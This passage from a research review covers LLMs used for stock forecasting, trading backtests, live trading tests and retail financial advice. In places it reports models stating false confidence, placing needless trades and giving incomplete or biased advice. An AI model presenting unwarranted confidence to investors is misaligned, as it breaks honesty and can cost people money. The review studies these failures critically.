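Chen and colleagues tried to correct these faults by changing the prompts. They told GPT-4o to think step by step, use a suitable statistical model, or avoid human biases. They also gave it advice drawn from research on the specific bias.

For forecasts of the whole market, the most effective prompt included a warning that investors tend to expect recent returns to continue and a request to consider whether they might reverse. It cut the weight on the latest month by about a third, while a general instruction to avoid biases did little. For single stocks, none of the prompts removed the optimism. Forecasts stayed 0.56 to 0.87 points a month above the historical average, compared with 0.61 points for the original prompt, so some of the changes made the optimism worse. Asking for the probability of each band of returns, which makes people less optimistic,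 didn't help either.

GPT-4o can list extrapolation and overconfidence among investors' common mistakes when asked, so it has the relevant knowledge. According to *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a January 2026 talk by Green, a real improvement probably requires changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning.

Changing how the data was presented had a larger effect. GPT-4o's forecasts were below the historical average when it was given a line chart of a stock's price and above it when it was given a bar chart of returns, a difference of 1.76 points a month. People tend to show the opposite pattern. An investor who uploads a price chart may therefore get a much lower forecast than one who uploads a chart of the returns.

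### Preferred stocks and other people's opinions

Models may also favour certain kinds of company whatever the evidence in the prompt, as Gemma did when Merchant and Levy asked it to pick airline shares. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models equally strong arguments for and against a share, so that any consistent choice had to come from the model. Most models preferred large companies. Most also preferred contrarian strategies, which go against recent price moves, whereas GPT-4o tended to do the opposite when given plain figures. The models often kept to their first judgement even when shown evidence against it.

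A preference like this can make a forecast look better supported than it is. If a model would have recommended Nvidia over Marlow before reading either company's accounts, its confidence after reading them partly reflects that earlier preference. Repeating the question without the company names would show how much the recommendation depended on the names.

Other people's opinions can also influence a model, as Wang and colleagues found when they gave models the analysts' average forecast as a starting point. To test the effect on confidence, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza told GPT-4o that analysts mostly agreed or mostly disagreed about a company's prospects, without saying whether the analysts were positive or negative. GPT-4o's internal confidence was slightly higher when the analysts agreed (0.480 versus 0.476), a statistically significant difference. Adding unrelated words such as "conviction"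 or "doubt" had no clear effect.

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza consider this reasonable behaviour, since agreement among experts normally suggests that a question is easier. But analysts can agree and be wrong, so an investor who wants an independent second opinion should ask the model for its forecast before showing it an analyst's rating.

### What inner confidence is worth

Inner confidence helped to separate good forecasts from bad ones in tests on news. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza gave GPT-4o 100,000 Reuters articles, each about one company, and asked whether the company's share return would be positive or negative. They divided the answers into fifths by inner confidence. GPT-4o was right about 51% of the time in the least confident fifth and 64.7% of the time in the most confident.

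Some of those answers may have been easy to get right, because an article could have been reporting a rise that had already happened. The articles came out between 10am and 2pm, but the researchers compared the answers with the return for the whole trading day.

GPT-4o's probabilities were far too high. In a related test with the same articles, its average inner confidence was about 0.48, so it typically gave its answer a probability of about 98%. Even the most confident fifth of its forecasts were far less accurate than that. Inner confidence was useful only for ranking forecasts.

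Chen, Didisheim and Somoza also used overnight news to build portfolios that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news, holding these positions from the market's open to its close. Each month they set a confidence threshold based on the previous three months, and compared portfolios built from forecasts above and below it. Daily trading would be expensive, so investors could not expect to keep all of the portfolios' returns.

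| Forecasts used | Return a year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.6% | −0.11 |

The loss on forecasts with low inner confidence was not statistically different from zero, so these forecasts probably had no value rather than doing harm. They came from about 18% of the articles, and leaving them out raised the Sharpe ratio by about a fifth. Stated confidence was less useful for filtering. GPT-4o's scores clustered around a few values, and the thresholds removed only about 5% of articles.

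The test period ran from October 2023, GPT-4o's training cutoff, to December 2024, so the training data should not have contained the outcomes. Adding the year before the cutoff did not change the ranking of the portfolios.

High inner confidence can also be a sign that the model is remembering the answer. When Chen, Didisheim and Somoza gave GPT-4o only the name of a stock index and a past date, its inner confidence averaged more than 0.45 when it recalled the day's return almost exactly and about 0.25 when it did not. In the news test, its confidence was no higher before the cutoff than after it, so memory probably played little part. But an investor who tests a model on old data and keeps only its most confident answers may be selecting the ones it remembers.

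### Choosing trades and sizing them

A trader can use confidence scores to choose which forecasts to act on or to decide how much to bet on each. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, point out that choosing the top few forecasts depends only on the order of the scores, while bet sizes depend on their values.

Suppose a model gives confidence scores of 0.99 for Marlow and 0.97 and 0.95 for two other companies. Its past forecasts were much less accurate than such scores imply, so a trader recalibrates the scores to 0.56, 0.54 and 0.53. Marlow still ranks first, so if the trader acts only on the best forecast, the trade is the same. If the trader instead sizes each bet in proportion to 2 × confidence − 1, which is zero for a coin toss and one for certainty, recalibration raises Marlow's share of the money from 35% to 46%.

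Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested recalibration and confidence filtering on headlines about 61 Nasdaq-100 companies, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set all the rules on 2021 data and tested them on 2022 and 2023. Recalibrating the models' token probabilities cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.47 to less than 0.05 but did not change which forecasts ranked highest. They also tried acting only on forecasts whose confidence was above a fixed threshold, but none of the 18 combinations of model, confidence measure and named or anonymised text gave a reliable improvement.

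The models predicted the next day's direction correctly only 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, worse than always giving the more common answer (53.8%), so there was little skill for a confidence threshold to pick out. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza used GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that their strategy worked best for smaller companies with few analysts, whose share prices may take longer to reflect news. Either difference could explain why a threshold worked in their test but not in this one.

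Recalibration seemed to help a great deal in setting bet sizes. Singh and Rezaeimanesh converted each confidence score into the 2021 success rate of predictions with such scores, and adjusted the overall size of the bets to match. This raised the average annual return, after a penalty for risk, from 2.7% to 12.0%. With the original scores, Qwen2.5-7B's portfolios were 2.3 to 2.8 times as volatile as intended.

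Several checks make the gain look much smaller. With a different risk control, which adjusted the total size of the bets about once a month, recalibration added only 1.6 points a year, which could be due to chance. Singh and Rezaeimanesh also shuffled the records of which forecasts had been right, which removed any real information for recalibration to use, and still got more than half of the original gain. Using the correct records added only 3.6 points to that. In later tests covering 2022 to 2025, with new rules each year, the gains were 0.7 to 1.5 points and not statistically reliable. The evidence that a model's confidence should determine the size of a bet is therefore weak, at least for models of this size.

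### Newer models

Models were still overconfident in more recent tests, though not on every kind of task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on general questions, mostly from outside finance. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. Forecasting earnings is hard, so models are likely to be overconfident when they do it.

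In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) used *KalshiBench* to test models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on events. All the questions were settled after October 1, 2025, the latest of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had to predict the outcomes. The prompt told them to be calibrated.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Wrong when over 90% confident |
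|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points | 32.4% |

Every model was overconfident. When the models were more than 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a well-calibrated forecaster. Their accuracy was only modestly better than the 60% they would have achieved by always answering "no". Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 from giving every question a 40% chance of "yes".

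Nel also concluded that extra reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, had the highest ECE (0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude). The GPT-5.2 figure is doubtful. The prompt asked how confident the model was that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 probably reported confidence in its own answer, since it answered "no" to 231 questions and gave a confidence below 50% only once. The ECE calculation would then have treated a "no" at 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes", and so counted correct "no" answers as large errors.

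The average confidence in the table avoids this problem, because it counts a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". By that measure, GPT-5.2 was still more overconfident than Claude and DeepSeek, so its extra reasoning did not make it well calibrated. But the study didn't compare the same model with and without extended reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning made calibration worse.

Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary chat models on one task. They asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to say how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. Reasoning models gave an average confidence of 53.5% and had a 54.2% chance of being right. For ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. A model can work out the right confidence for this task from population statistics,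 but no table gives the probabilities for Marlow's next order or an election. Only eight of the Kalshi questions were in the financial category, so neither test shows how well these models are calibrated on earnings.

A model can also show its uncertainty by declining to answer. One measure takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often it guessed instead of declining. A model with a lower rate can still give more false answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 8, which gives a rate of 60%. Another answers 50 correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines 30. Its rate is 40%, but it gives eight more false answers. The measure is also better suited to facts that a model could have learned than to forecasts, because nobody knows next year's earnings. A model that declined whenever it was unsure would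 never forecast earnings, so investors need it to answer and give a realistic probability.

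## From forecasts to trading returns

A model's earnings forecast can be accurate, and its stated confidence realistic, without making money for anyone who trades on it. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so a forecast is valuable only where it improves on the one built into the price. In an earlier example, Marlow's earnings rose from $3.50 to $3.60 a share, but its shares probably fell, because the $42 price was based on expected earnings of $3.80.

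The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect all available information. If this were exactly true, investors would gain nothing from having a person or a machine read public accounts. Studies of LLM trading look for exceptions, mostly among small companies that few analysts follow.

### Long-short portfolios, costs, Sharpe ratio and alpha

Researchers usually test forecasts with a long-short portfolio. On the long side, an investor buys the shares expected to do best. On the short side, the investor borrows the shares expected to do worst, sells them, and buys them back later to return to the lender. If the whole market falls by 10%, the gain on the short side roughly cancels the loss on the long side, so the result depends mostly on the choice of shares.

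Suppose a fund takes ten positions of $10,000 each month, five long and five short, and is right about six of them. If each correct choice gains 2% and each wrong one loses 2%, the fund makes 6 × $200 − 4 × $200 = $400 before trading costs. These costs include commission, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, and the effect of the fund's own orders on the price. If they come to 0.2% each time the fund opens or closes a position, they total 10 × 2 × $20 = $400, so the fund earns nothing despite its 60% hit rate. Even without trading costs, it would earn nothing if its wrong choices lost 3% instead of 2%.

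Before costs, the fund made $400 with $50,000 on each side, or 0.8% a month. The Sharpe ratio compares a return with its variability by dividing the average return above the interest on cash by the standard deviation of returns. For long-short portfolios, researchers often leave out the interest because the short sales pay for the purchases. If the monthly returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the monthly ratio is 0.4. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual ratio of about 1.4, which falls to zero after costs.

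Alpha is the return that exposure to known risk factors doesn't explain. The simplest version uses one factor, the market:

fund's return − cash return = α + β × (market return − cash return) + random error

β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. Suppose the market beats cash by 10% in a year and a fund with a β of 1.3 beats it by 13%. Its alpha is zero, because an investor could have earned the same 13% by borrowing money to buy more of the index. The three-factor model also allows for the different returns of small and large companies, and of cheap and expensive shares relative to the companies' book value. Some studies use "alpha" for any return above an index, which makes no adjustment for risk.

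### Two early successes

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (first released in 2023 and published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026), Lopez-Lira and Tang asked ChatGPT whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. They built portfolios that bought the shares with good news and shorted those with bad news. The headlines began in October 2021, just after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it couldn't have memorised the returns. An early version of the paper reported a gain of more than 500% by the end of 2022, before trading costs.

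In a later version of their paper, Lopez-Lira and Tang separated the initial price jump from the drift that followed. GPT-4's scores matched the direction of the jump on about 90% of days, but investors could not trade on it because it happened before they could act on the headline. The scores also predicted the drift, especially for small companies and after bad news. Both kinds of trade are expensive, because small companies' shares have wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and profiting from bad news means borrowing shares. Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that returns fell as more people used LLMs, which would be expected if prices had begun to reflect the information LLMs extract from news.

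Gao and colleagues repeated this test with Llama 3.3, and their results support the basic finding. After the model's cutoff, its forecasts implied that shares with good headlines would return about 0.87 percentage points more the next day than shares with bad ones. A portfolio that replaces all its positions every day pays four sets of costs (to buy, to sell, to short and to buy back), so it would break even at a cost of about 0.22% a trade. The news portfolios that Chen, Didisheim and Somoza built with GPT-4o returned 39.6% a year, or about 0.16% a day, so they would break even at 0.04% a trade. Shares in the largest US companies may cost less than that to trade, but shares in small companies rarely do.

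In the Chicago study, Kim and colleagues traded much less often. They formed portfolios each 30 June, about three months after companies had published their accounts, and held them for a year. They took the companies for which GPT-4 predicted a moderate or large change in earnings, and ranked the predicted rises and the predicted falls separately by the average probability the model had given its own tokens. They then bought the top-ranked rises and shorted the top-ranked falls. For the neural network and the logistic regression, they bought the tenth of companies with the highest probability of a rise and shorted the tenth with the lowest. GPT-4's portfolios had a three-factor alpha of more than 12% a year, and its advantage was strongest in small firms.

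Trading once a year keeps costs low, and the three-month wait means that the profits didn't depend on reacting quickly. But small firms are also the hardest to short, and a large fund's trades would move their prices. The three factors also omit profitability, and earlier research had found that more profitable companies' shares tend to earn higher returns, so part of GPT-4's alpha may come from this known effect. The study tested for memory across companies in general, but the portfolios held only the most confident forecasts, so memory may also have contributed to the returns. Kim and colleagues later withdrew the whole study, so these returns are at best provisional.

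### How a backtest can flatter a strategy

Most evidence on trading comes from backtests, which apply a strategy to past data. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe five biases that make backtests look too good. Of the 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that they reviewed, only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias and only 1.2% discussed survivorship bias. The group includes Lopez-Lira and Bradford Levy, who have reached very different conclusions about LLMs in finance.

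Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or left the stock exchange. Suppose Marlow had nine competitors a decade ago, and nine of the ten companies have since returned 10% while one went bankrupt. An investor who put the same amount into all ten would have lost 1%. A researcher who takes the names from today's listings would find only the nine survivors and record a gain of 10%.

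Narrative bias is a model's tendency to produce a coherent story that the evidence doesn't support. A summary of a company's earnings call might describe steady growth and leave out the unsold inventory. In a backtest, a plausible explanation for each trade can also persuade researchers that a lucky result came from insight.

Objective bias comes from training that rewards models for answering confidently rather than admitting uncertainty. In trading, a model with this bias recommends buying or selling when the evidence favours doing nothing, and every unnecessary trade costs money.

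Cost bias means ignoring trading costs, delays and the price of running the model. The price of running the model matters more for smaller funds. Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 a question in Vals AI's benchmark. At that rate, asking one question about each of 500 companies every quarter would cost $8,760 a year, which is almost 9% of a $100,000 portfolio but less than 0.01% of a $100m fund.

Trying many strategies on the same data causes another problem, known as data snooping. If a researcher tests 20 worthless strategies, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

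### Longer tests of published strategies

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a testing system called FINSABER to see whether published gains held up without these biases. Many earlier tests had been very short. The trading agent FinMem was tested on five shares over six months, and another system, TradingAgents, on three shares over three months.

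They first repeated FinMem's test on four shares from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem stores news and the results of its past trades, and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The table shows the total return on each share.

| Share | Buying and holding | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% |
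| Netflix | +43.1% | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | +21.2% | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% |

The reruns did worse than the original on every share. Results also varied greatly with the underlying model, but not consistently, since the larger GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini only on Microsoft. Such erratic differences suggest that results from six months on four shares mostly reflect luck.

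Li and colleagues then tested FinMem and a similar agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They drew shares from the companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at the time, including those later delisted. On shares picked at random, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent returned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% a year. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding (14.0% a year against 9.9%), but with a much lower Sharpe ratio. Its alpha on these shares was 6.6%, which could easily be due to luck.

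The agents took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In years when the index lost at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28 for buying and holding, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. FinMem also traded far more than FinAgent and spent five to nine times as large a share on commission.

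The models' training data probably covered much of this period, which should have helped them, so the poor results are convincing evidence against these two agents. The results are weaker evidence about LLMs in general, because both agents chose when to trade single shares rather than managing a whole portfolio, and they used models much less capable than those of 2026.

### Ten newer models in the Chinese market

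*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models over a longer period than most studies. Ten LLMs managed portfolios of shares from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. To prevent the models from relying on memory, the researchers replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers. When they asked ten LLMs to identify the company from the disguised data, none was right on its first guess more than 3% of the time. Trading costs were 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

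The table gives each model's total return for the period and its turnover, which is the value of the shares it traded in a year as a multiple of its portfolio. Selection alpha, in percentage points over the whole period, is the return left after subtracting the returns from the market and from nine investment styles, such as favouring volatile shares or recent winners.

| Investor | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Turnover a year | Selection alpha |
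|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | 1.13 | 32 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | 0.98 | 14 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | 1.15 | 14 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | 0.98 | 32 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | 0.89 | 44 | −7.4 |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9% | – | 0 | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | 0.49 | 25 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | 0.29 | 101 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | 0.19 | 73 | −43.0 |
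| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 0.10 | 100 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −0.34 | 85 | −77.8 |

Half of the models beat the index, and the best finished 110 points ahead of the worst. But only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha, and it was only slightly above zero. By this measure, the others would have done better if they had kept the same exposure to the market and the nine styles without picking particular shares. Zhu and colleagues treat the gains from styles as passive, which may be slightly harsh, since choosing the right style for the period could also take skill.

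Heavy trading explains part of the gap between the best and worst models. The average cost was 0.1% a trade, assuming equal amounts of buying and selling, so Gemini and GLM paid about 10% of their portfolios a year in trading costs and GPT-5.5 about 1.4%. The prompt allowed the models to do nothing, but in a related test over ten shorter periods, with the companies' names hidden, Claude still placed orders on about 98% of days, which looks like objective bias.

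Zhu and colleagues do not test whether the lead over the index could be luck, but their figures allow a rough check. The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio, but for the return above an index. Multiplying the annual ratio by the square root of the number of years gives a t-statistic, and researchers usually want at least 2 before they rule out chance. Qwen's ratio was 0.48 over 2.2 years, which gives about 0.7. At that ratio, it would take about 17 years to reach 2. Qwen was also the best of ten models, and the best of ten unskilled investors would usually look good. Kimi's poor result gives a t-statistic of −1.1, so it could also be chance.

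Repeated runs of the same model also seem to have differed. GPT-5.5's median run returned 61.3%, but its daily returns, averaged across runs, add up to 36.9%. Compounding explains some of that gap, though the gaps for the other leading models were much smaller.

The test gave the models only prices and trading volumes, with no company accounts or news, so it shows little about whether financial analysis can earn money. Conventional machine-learning models did at least as well on that kind of data. Of the 18 that Zhu and colleagues trained on earlier years, 14 beat the index. The best returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, compared with 1.13 for Qwen.

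### Live trading

A live test removes look-ahead bias. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, reports one that ran for ten months from April 2025. At the start of each month, four AI services scored every company in the IBEX 35, Spain's main stock index. A model portfolio then bought shares in the five highest-scoring companies and shorted the five lowest-scoring.

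They compared three ways of questioning the services. With a simple prompt, they asked which shares would beat the market. With a structured prompt, they specified a formula with six weighted categories, including valuation, growth and recent news. In the third version, a person checked the structured answers and had the service correct its mistakes. The table shows the average monthly return above the index, and the proportion of all 35 companies that the services correctly classed as beating or trailing the index.

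| Prompt | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini | Perplexity | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 57.9% |
| Structured, with human correction | 3.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 57.1% |

Forecasts from the simple prompt were right more than half the time but produced no statistically significant excess return. Human correction raised the average return while slightly lowering accuracy, which is possible because only the ten most extreme scores affected the portfolio. The structured prompt alone gave statistically significant results only for Gemini and Perplexity.

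Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that LLMs can beat the market but need close human supervision. The mistakes they describe support the need for it. One service mistook the accounts of the German company Amadeus Fire for those of the Spanish company Amadeus IT Group, and others treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign.

The evidence that the strategy beats the market is weaker. Ten months is a short test, as Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk acknowledge, and the paper doesn't mention trading costs. If the portfolio replaced every position each month at 0.1% a trade, costs of 0.4% a month would wipe out the simple prompt's return but leave most of the other two returns. The index is also an odd benchmark for a long-short portfolio, which has little exposure to the market.

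The study also can't separate the LLMs' contribution from the effects of the formula and the human reviewers. The structured prompt fixed the categories and their weights, so a spreadsheet with good data could have calculated most of the score. Human corrections sometimes continued after the first trading day of the month, so although the reviewers used only information from before the cutoff, they could have known how prices had moved since. A better comparison would have included the same formula without an LLM, and an analyst working alone with the formula.

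Adding companies' official filings raised the simple prompt's monthly excess return to 1.0%, but lowered the structured prompt's to 1.7% and the corrected version's to 2.0%. Much of the fall came from DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents in full.

A second live test shows that a model's ranking in one period may not carry over to another. *NextFund* (2026) ran eight LLMs on seven large Chinese companies in the first half of 2026. GLM-5.1 had the highest return in the first quarter, at 9.8%, and Kimi-K2.6 had the best Sharpe ratio. In the second quarter every model lost money, and Kimi lost the least. These two models took the last two places in the Chinese test by Zhu and colleagues. The two tests used different companies, information and trading systems, so a model's ranking in one is a poor guide to its performance in another.

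### Equal weighting before and after the cutoff

*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, October 2026) compares LLM portfolios with one that puts the same amount into every asset, a strategy that requires no view on which assets will do better and is surprisingly hard to beat. It scores portfolios by their return after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk.

In one test, LLMs divided money among five asset classes each month from May 2020 to March 2026. GPT-4.1-mini, which has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, beat equal weighting by 0.08 points a month before that date and trailed it by the same amount afterwards. Luck alone would produce a change at least that large about a third of the time. But five of the six models with published cutoffs trailed equal weighting after their cutoff dates, so there was little sign of skill on new data.

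Memory may explain part of the earlier advantage. When Wu and colleagues gave the models only a date, the models could recall the next month's returns for dates before their cutoffs but hardly at all for later ones. However, hiding the dates did not remove the advantage, so the earlier period may also have suited the investments the models tended to choose.

GPT-4.1-mini did worse than equal weighting in two other tests, but one of those results depended on a single month. With 99 assets, equal weighting scored 2.0% a month in 2023 and 2024, while the LLM without stored experience scored 1.6% at best. Cryptocurrencies rose by 129% in November 2024, and an equally weighted portfolio held some automatically. Without that month, two of the LLM methods would have been slightly ahead.

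Many trading agents also store lessons from past trades. Wu and colleagues found that the credit an agent gives a lesson closely follows the market, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. If Marlow's shares rise along with everything else, the agent credits whatever lesson it used that day. Wu and colleagues' agent, MemTrial, removes the market's effect by comparing decisions made on the same day with and without each lesson. On the 99-asset and four-share tests, it did better than the other LLM methods, largely because it acted on its lessons in fewer than 1% of decisions and otherwise stayed close to equal weighting.

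### What would show skill

The strongest evidence that LLMs can predict returns comes from news. Lopez-Lira and Tang; Gao and colleagues; and Chen, Didisheim and Somoza all found that LLMs' readings of headlines or articles predicted returns after the models' training cutoffs. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) also reports that an AI agent's real-time assessments predict share returns.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the strongest of these results. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 needs about a year to reach a t-statistic of 2, while one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. The GPT-4o news portfolios had a ratio of 4.24 over about fifteen months, so the main doubt about them is whether the profits would survive trading costs. For strategies that pick shares each month, the main doubt is still luck, because ten months is long enough to reach a t-statistic of 2 only if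 the ratio is above about 2.2.

A convincing test would fix the model, the prompt and the trading rules in advance and then run for several years. It would subtract all costs, including those of borrowing shares, and adjust for known factors. Fu also recommends reporting capacity, meaning how much money a strategy can handle before its own orders move prices against it. The benchmarks should include equal weighting, a conventional trained model and, for a structured prompt, the same formula without an LLM. Researchers would also need to report every strategy they tried.

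A strategy that passed could still stop working as more investors adopted it. GPT-4 and Gemini made the same forecast for most companies in the Chicago study, so funds using different models might make many of the same trades.

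## Investors who rely on the answers

An investor who asks a chatbot whether to buy a company's shares has to decide how far to trust a single answer, whereas a fund can test a model's forecasts for years before trading on them. Overreliance means following advice more than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means following it less than that.

Suppose an investor and a model both forecast the direction of earnings at 100 companies. For 20 of them, the investor has read news that the model lacks, such as an insurer's agreement to pay for flood damage, and is right 80% of the time, while the model is right 50% of the time. For the other 80, the investor is guessing and is right half the time, while the model is right 62.5% of the time. An investor who always follows the model gets 60 companies right, and one who always ignores it gets 56. Following the model on the 80 and ignoring it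 on the 20 gets 66 right, the best result. Compared with that, overreliance on the model leads to six fewer correct forecasts, and underreliance leads to ten fewer.

To reach 66, the investor has to know which companies belong to the 20. Li and colleagues argue that once analysis is easy to produce, judging its quality becomes the main difficulty. Until recently, investors who couldn't read a balance sheet had to get a forecast from someone else or do without. Now a chatbot can write one in seconds, and a wrong forecast reads as smoothly as a right one. The model's stated confidence helps little, because models tend to be overconfident about hard forecasts.

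People who already understand accounts may gain more from AI. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* summarises a 2024 paper by Kim, Muhn, Nikolaev and two colleagues. Compared with reading the transcripts, AI summaries of earnings calls, written to suit the reader's level, improved forecasts of next year's earnings by 18% among sophisticated participants and 7% among the others, widening the gap between them. The calls dated from 2010 to 2022, so the summaries could reflect some hindsight if the model's training data included the later results.

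### How many investors ask

Estimates of how many investors use AI vary widely. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites several surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used it for investment information or financial decisions. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gives details of one of these, a survey of 836 British retail investors (people who invest their own money) by the polling firm Opinium. In that survey, 54% had used AI for investment information and 43% would use it when deciding where to invest.

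Other surveys give lower figures. An April 2026 report by the accounting firm EY found that 49% of respondents had used AI in the previous six months to help with saving or investing, but only 21% had used it for product recommendations (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). YouGov found that only 14% of Americans who invest without an adviser said they used AI tools. The gap probably comes partly from the wording, since more people have looked something up with AI than regularly use it to invest. *The Early Adopters*, by Walster and Waters, reports that the share of Americans who had asked a chatbot for financial advice rose from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2025.

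Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1.7 million investor questions about shares on a large Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. Questions increased around company announcements, but the increases largely followed media coverage. Investors also appeared to rely on AI more when managers' voluntary disclosures were less informative.

### Wrong answers and inconsistent ones

In September 2026 Saturn, a British firm that supplies AI software to financial advisers, reported that chatbots had failed 57% of the questions in its test. The questions covered subjects such as debt, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, so they tested knowledge of financial rules more than analysis of companies. Randall reports that Saturn asked 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, 121 questions five times each. The headline figures exclude one model its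 developer had retired.

| Answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hard questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5 with reasoning) | 39% |

Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under this standard, a model that includes each required point 85% of the time, independently of the others, will pass a question with five such points only 44% of the time.

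Omissions (incomplete answers and missing figures, limits or deadlines) made up 55.5% of the failures, or nearly a third of all answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and out-of-date guidance 2.3%, which is about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. An omission can still be expensive, for example if the missing fact is a tax deadline. But the test doesn't support some headlines' claim that the answers were "wrong 57% of the time", which suggests that most were false. Saturn has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers compete with free chatbots.

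Chatbots' advice can also vary with a person's race and gender. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study in which Chatterjee and Cude gave seven chatbots three fictional cases, changing only those two details. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Claude recommended $37,500 regardless of race or gender, about $10,000 more than the other chatbots' average. Meta AI suggested safer portfolios with fewer stocks for women. All seven recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year, which is standard advice.

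Chatterjee said the advice was not necessarily wrong, and suggested that a model may predict that a minority worker will take longer to find a new job. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers need many repeated runs to tell a demographic difference from chance.

How investors word their questions can affect the advice they get more than a gender label does. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 requests for advice that people had written themselves. Its recommendations on how much to hold in shares differed between men and women. About two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the remaining third appeared when the researchers attached a gender label to otherwise identical prompts. The researchers expect the questions people ask to limit the quality of advice even as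 models improve.

### Whether the advice suits the investor

A portfolio recommendation has no single right answer, so researchers compare it with professional portfolios or with economic theory. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 LLMs to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles that varied in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. The models generally took the important characteristics into account, and the portfolios' past returns were similar to those of professionally managed benchmarks.

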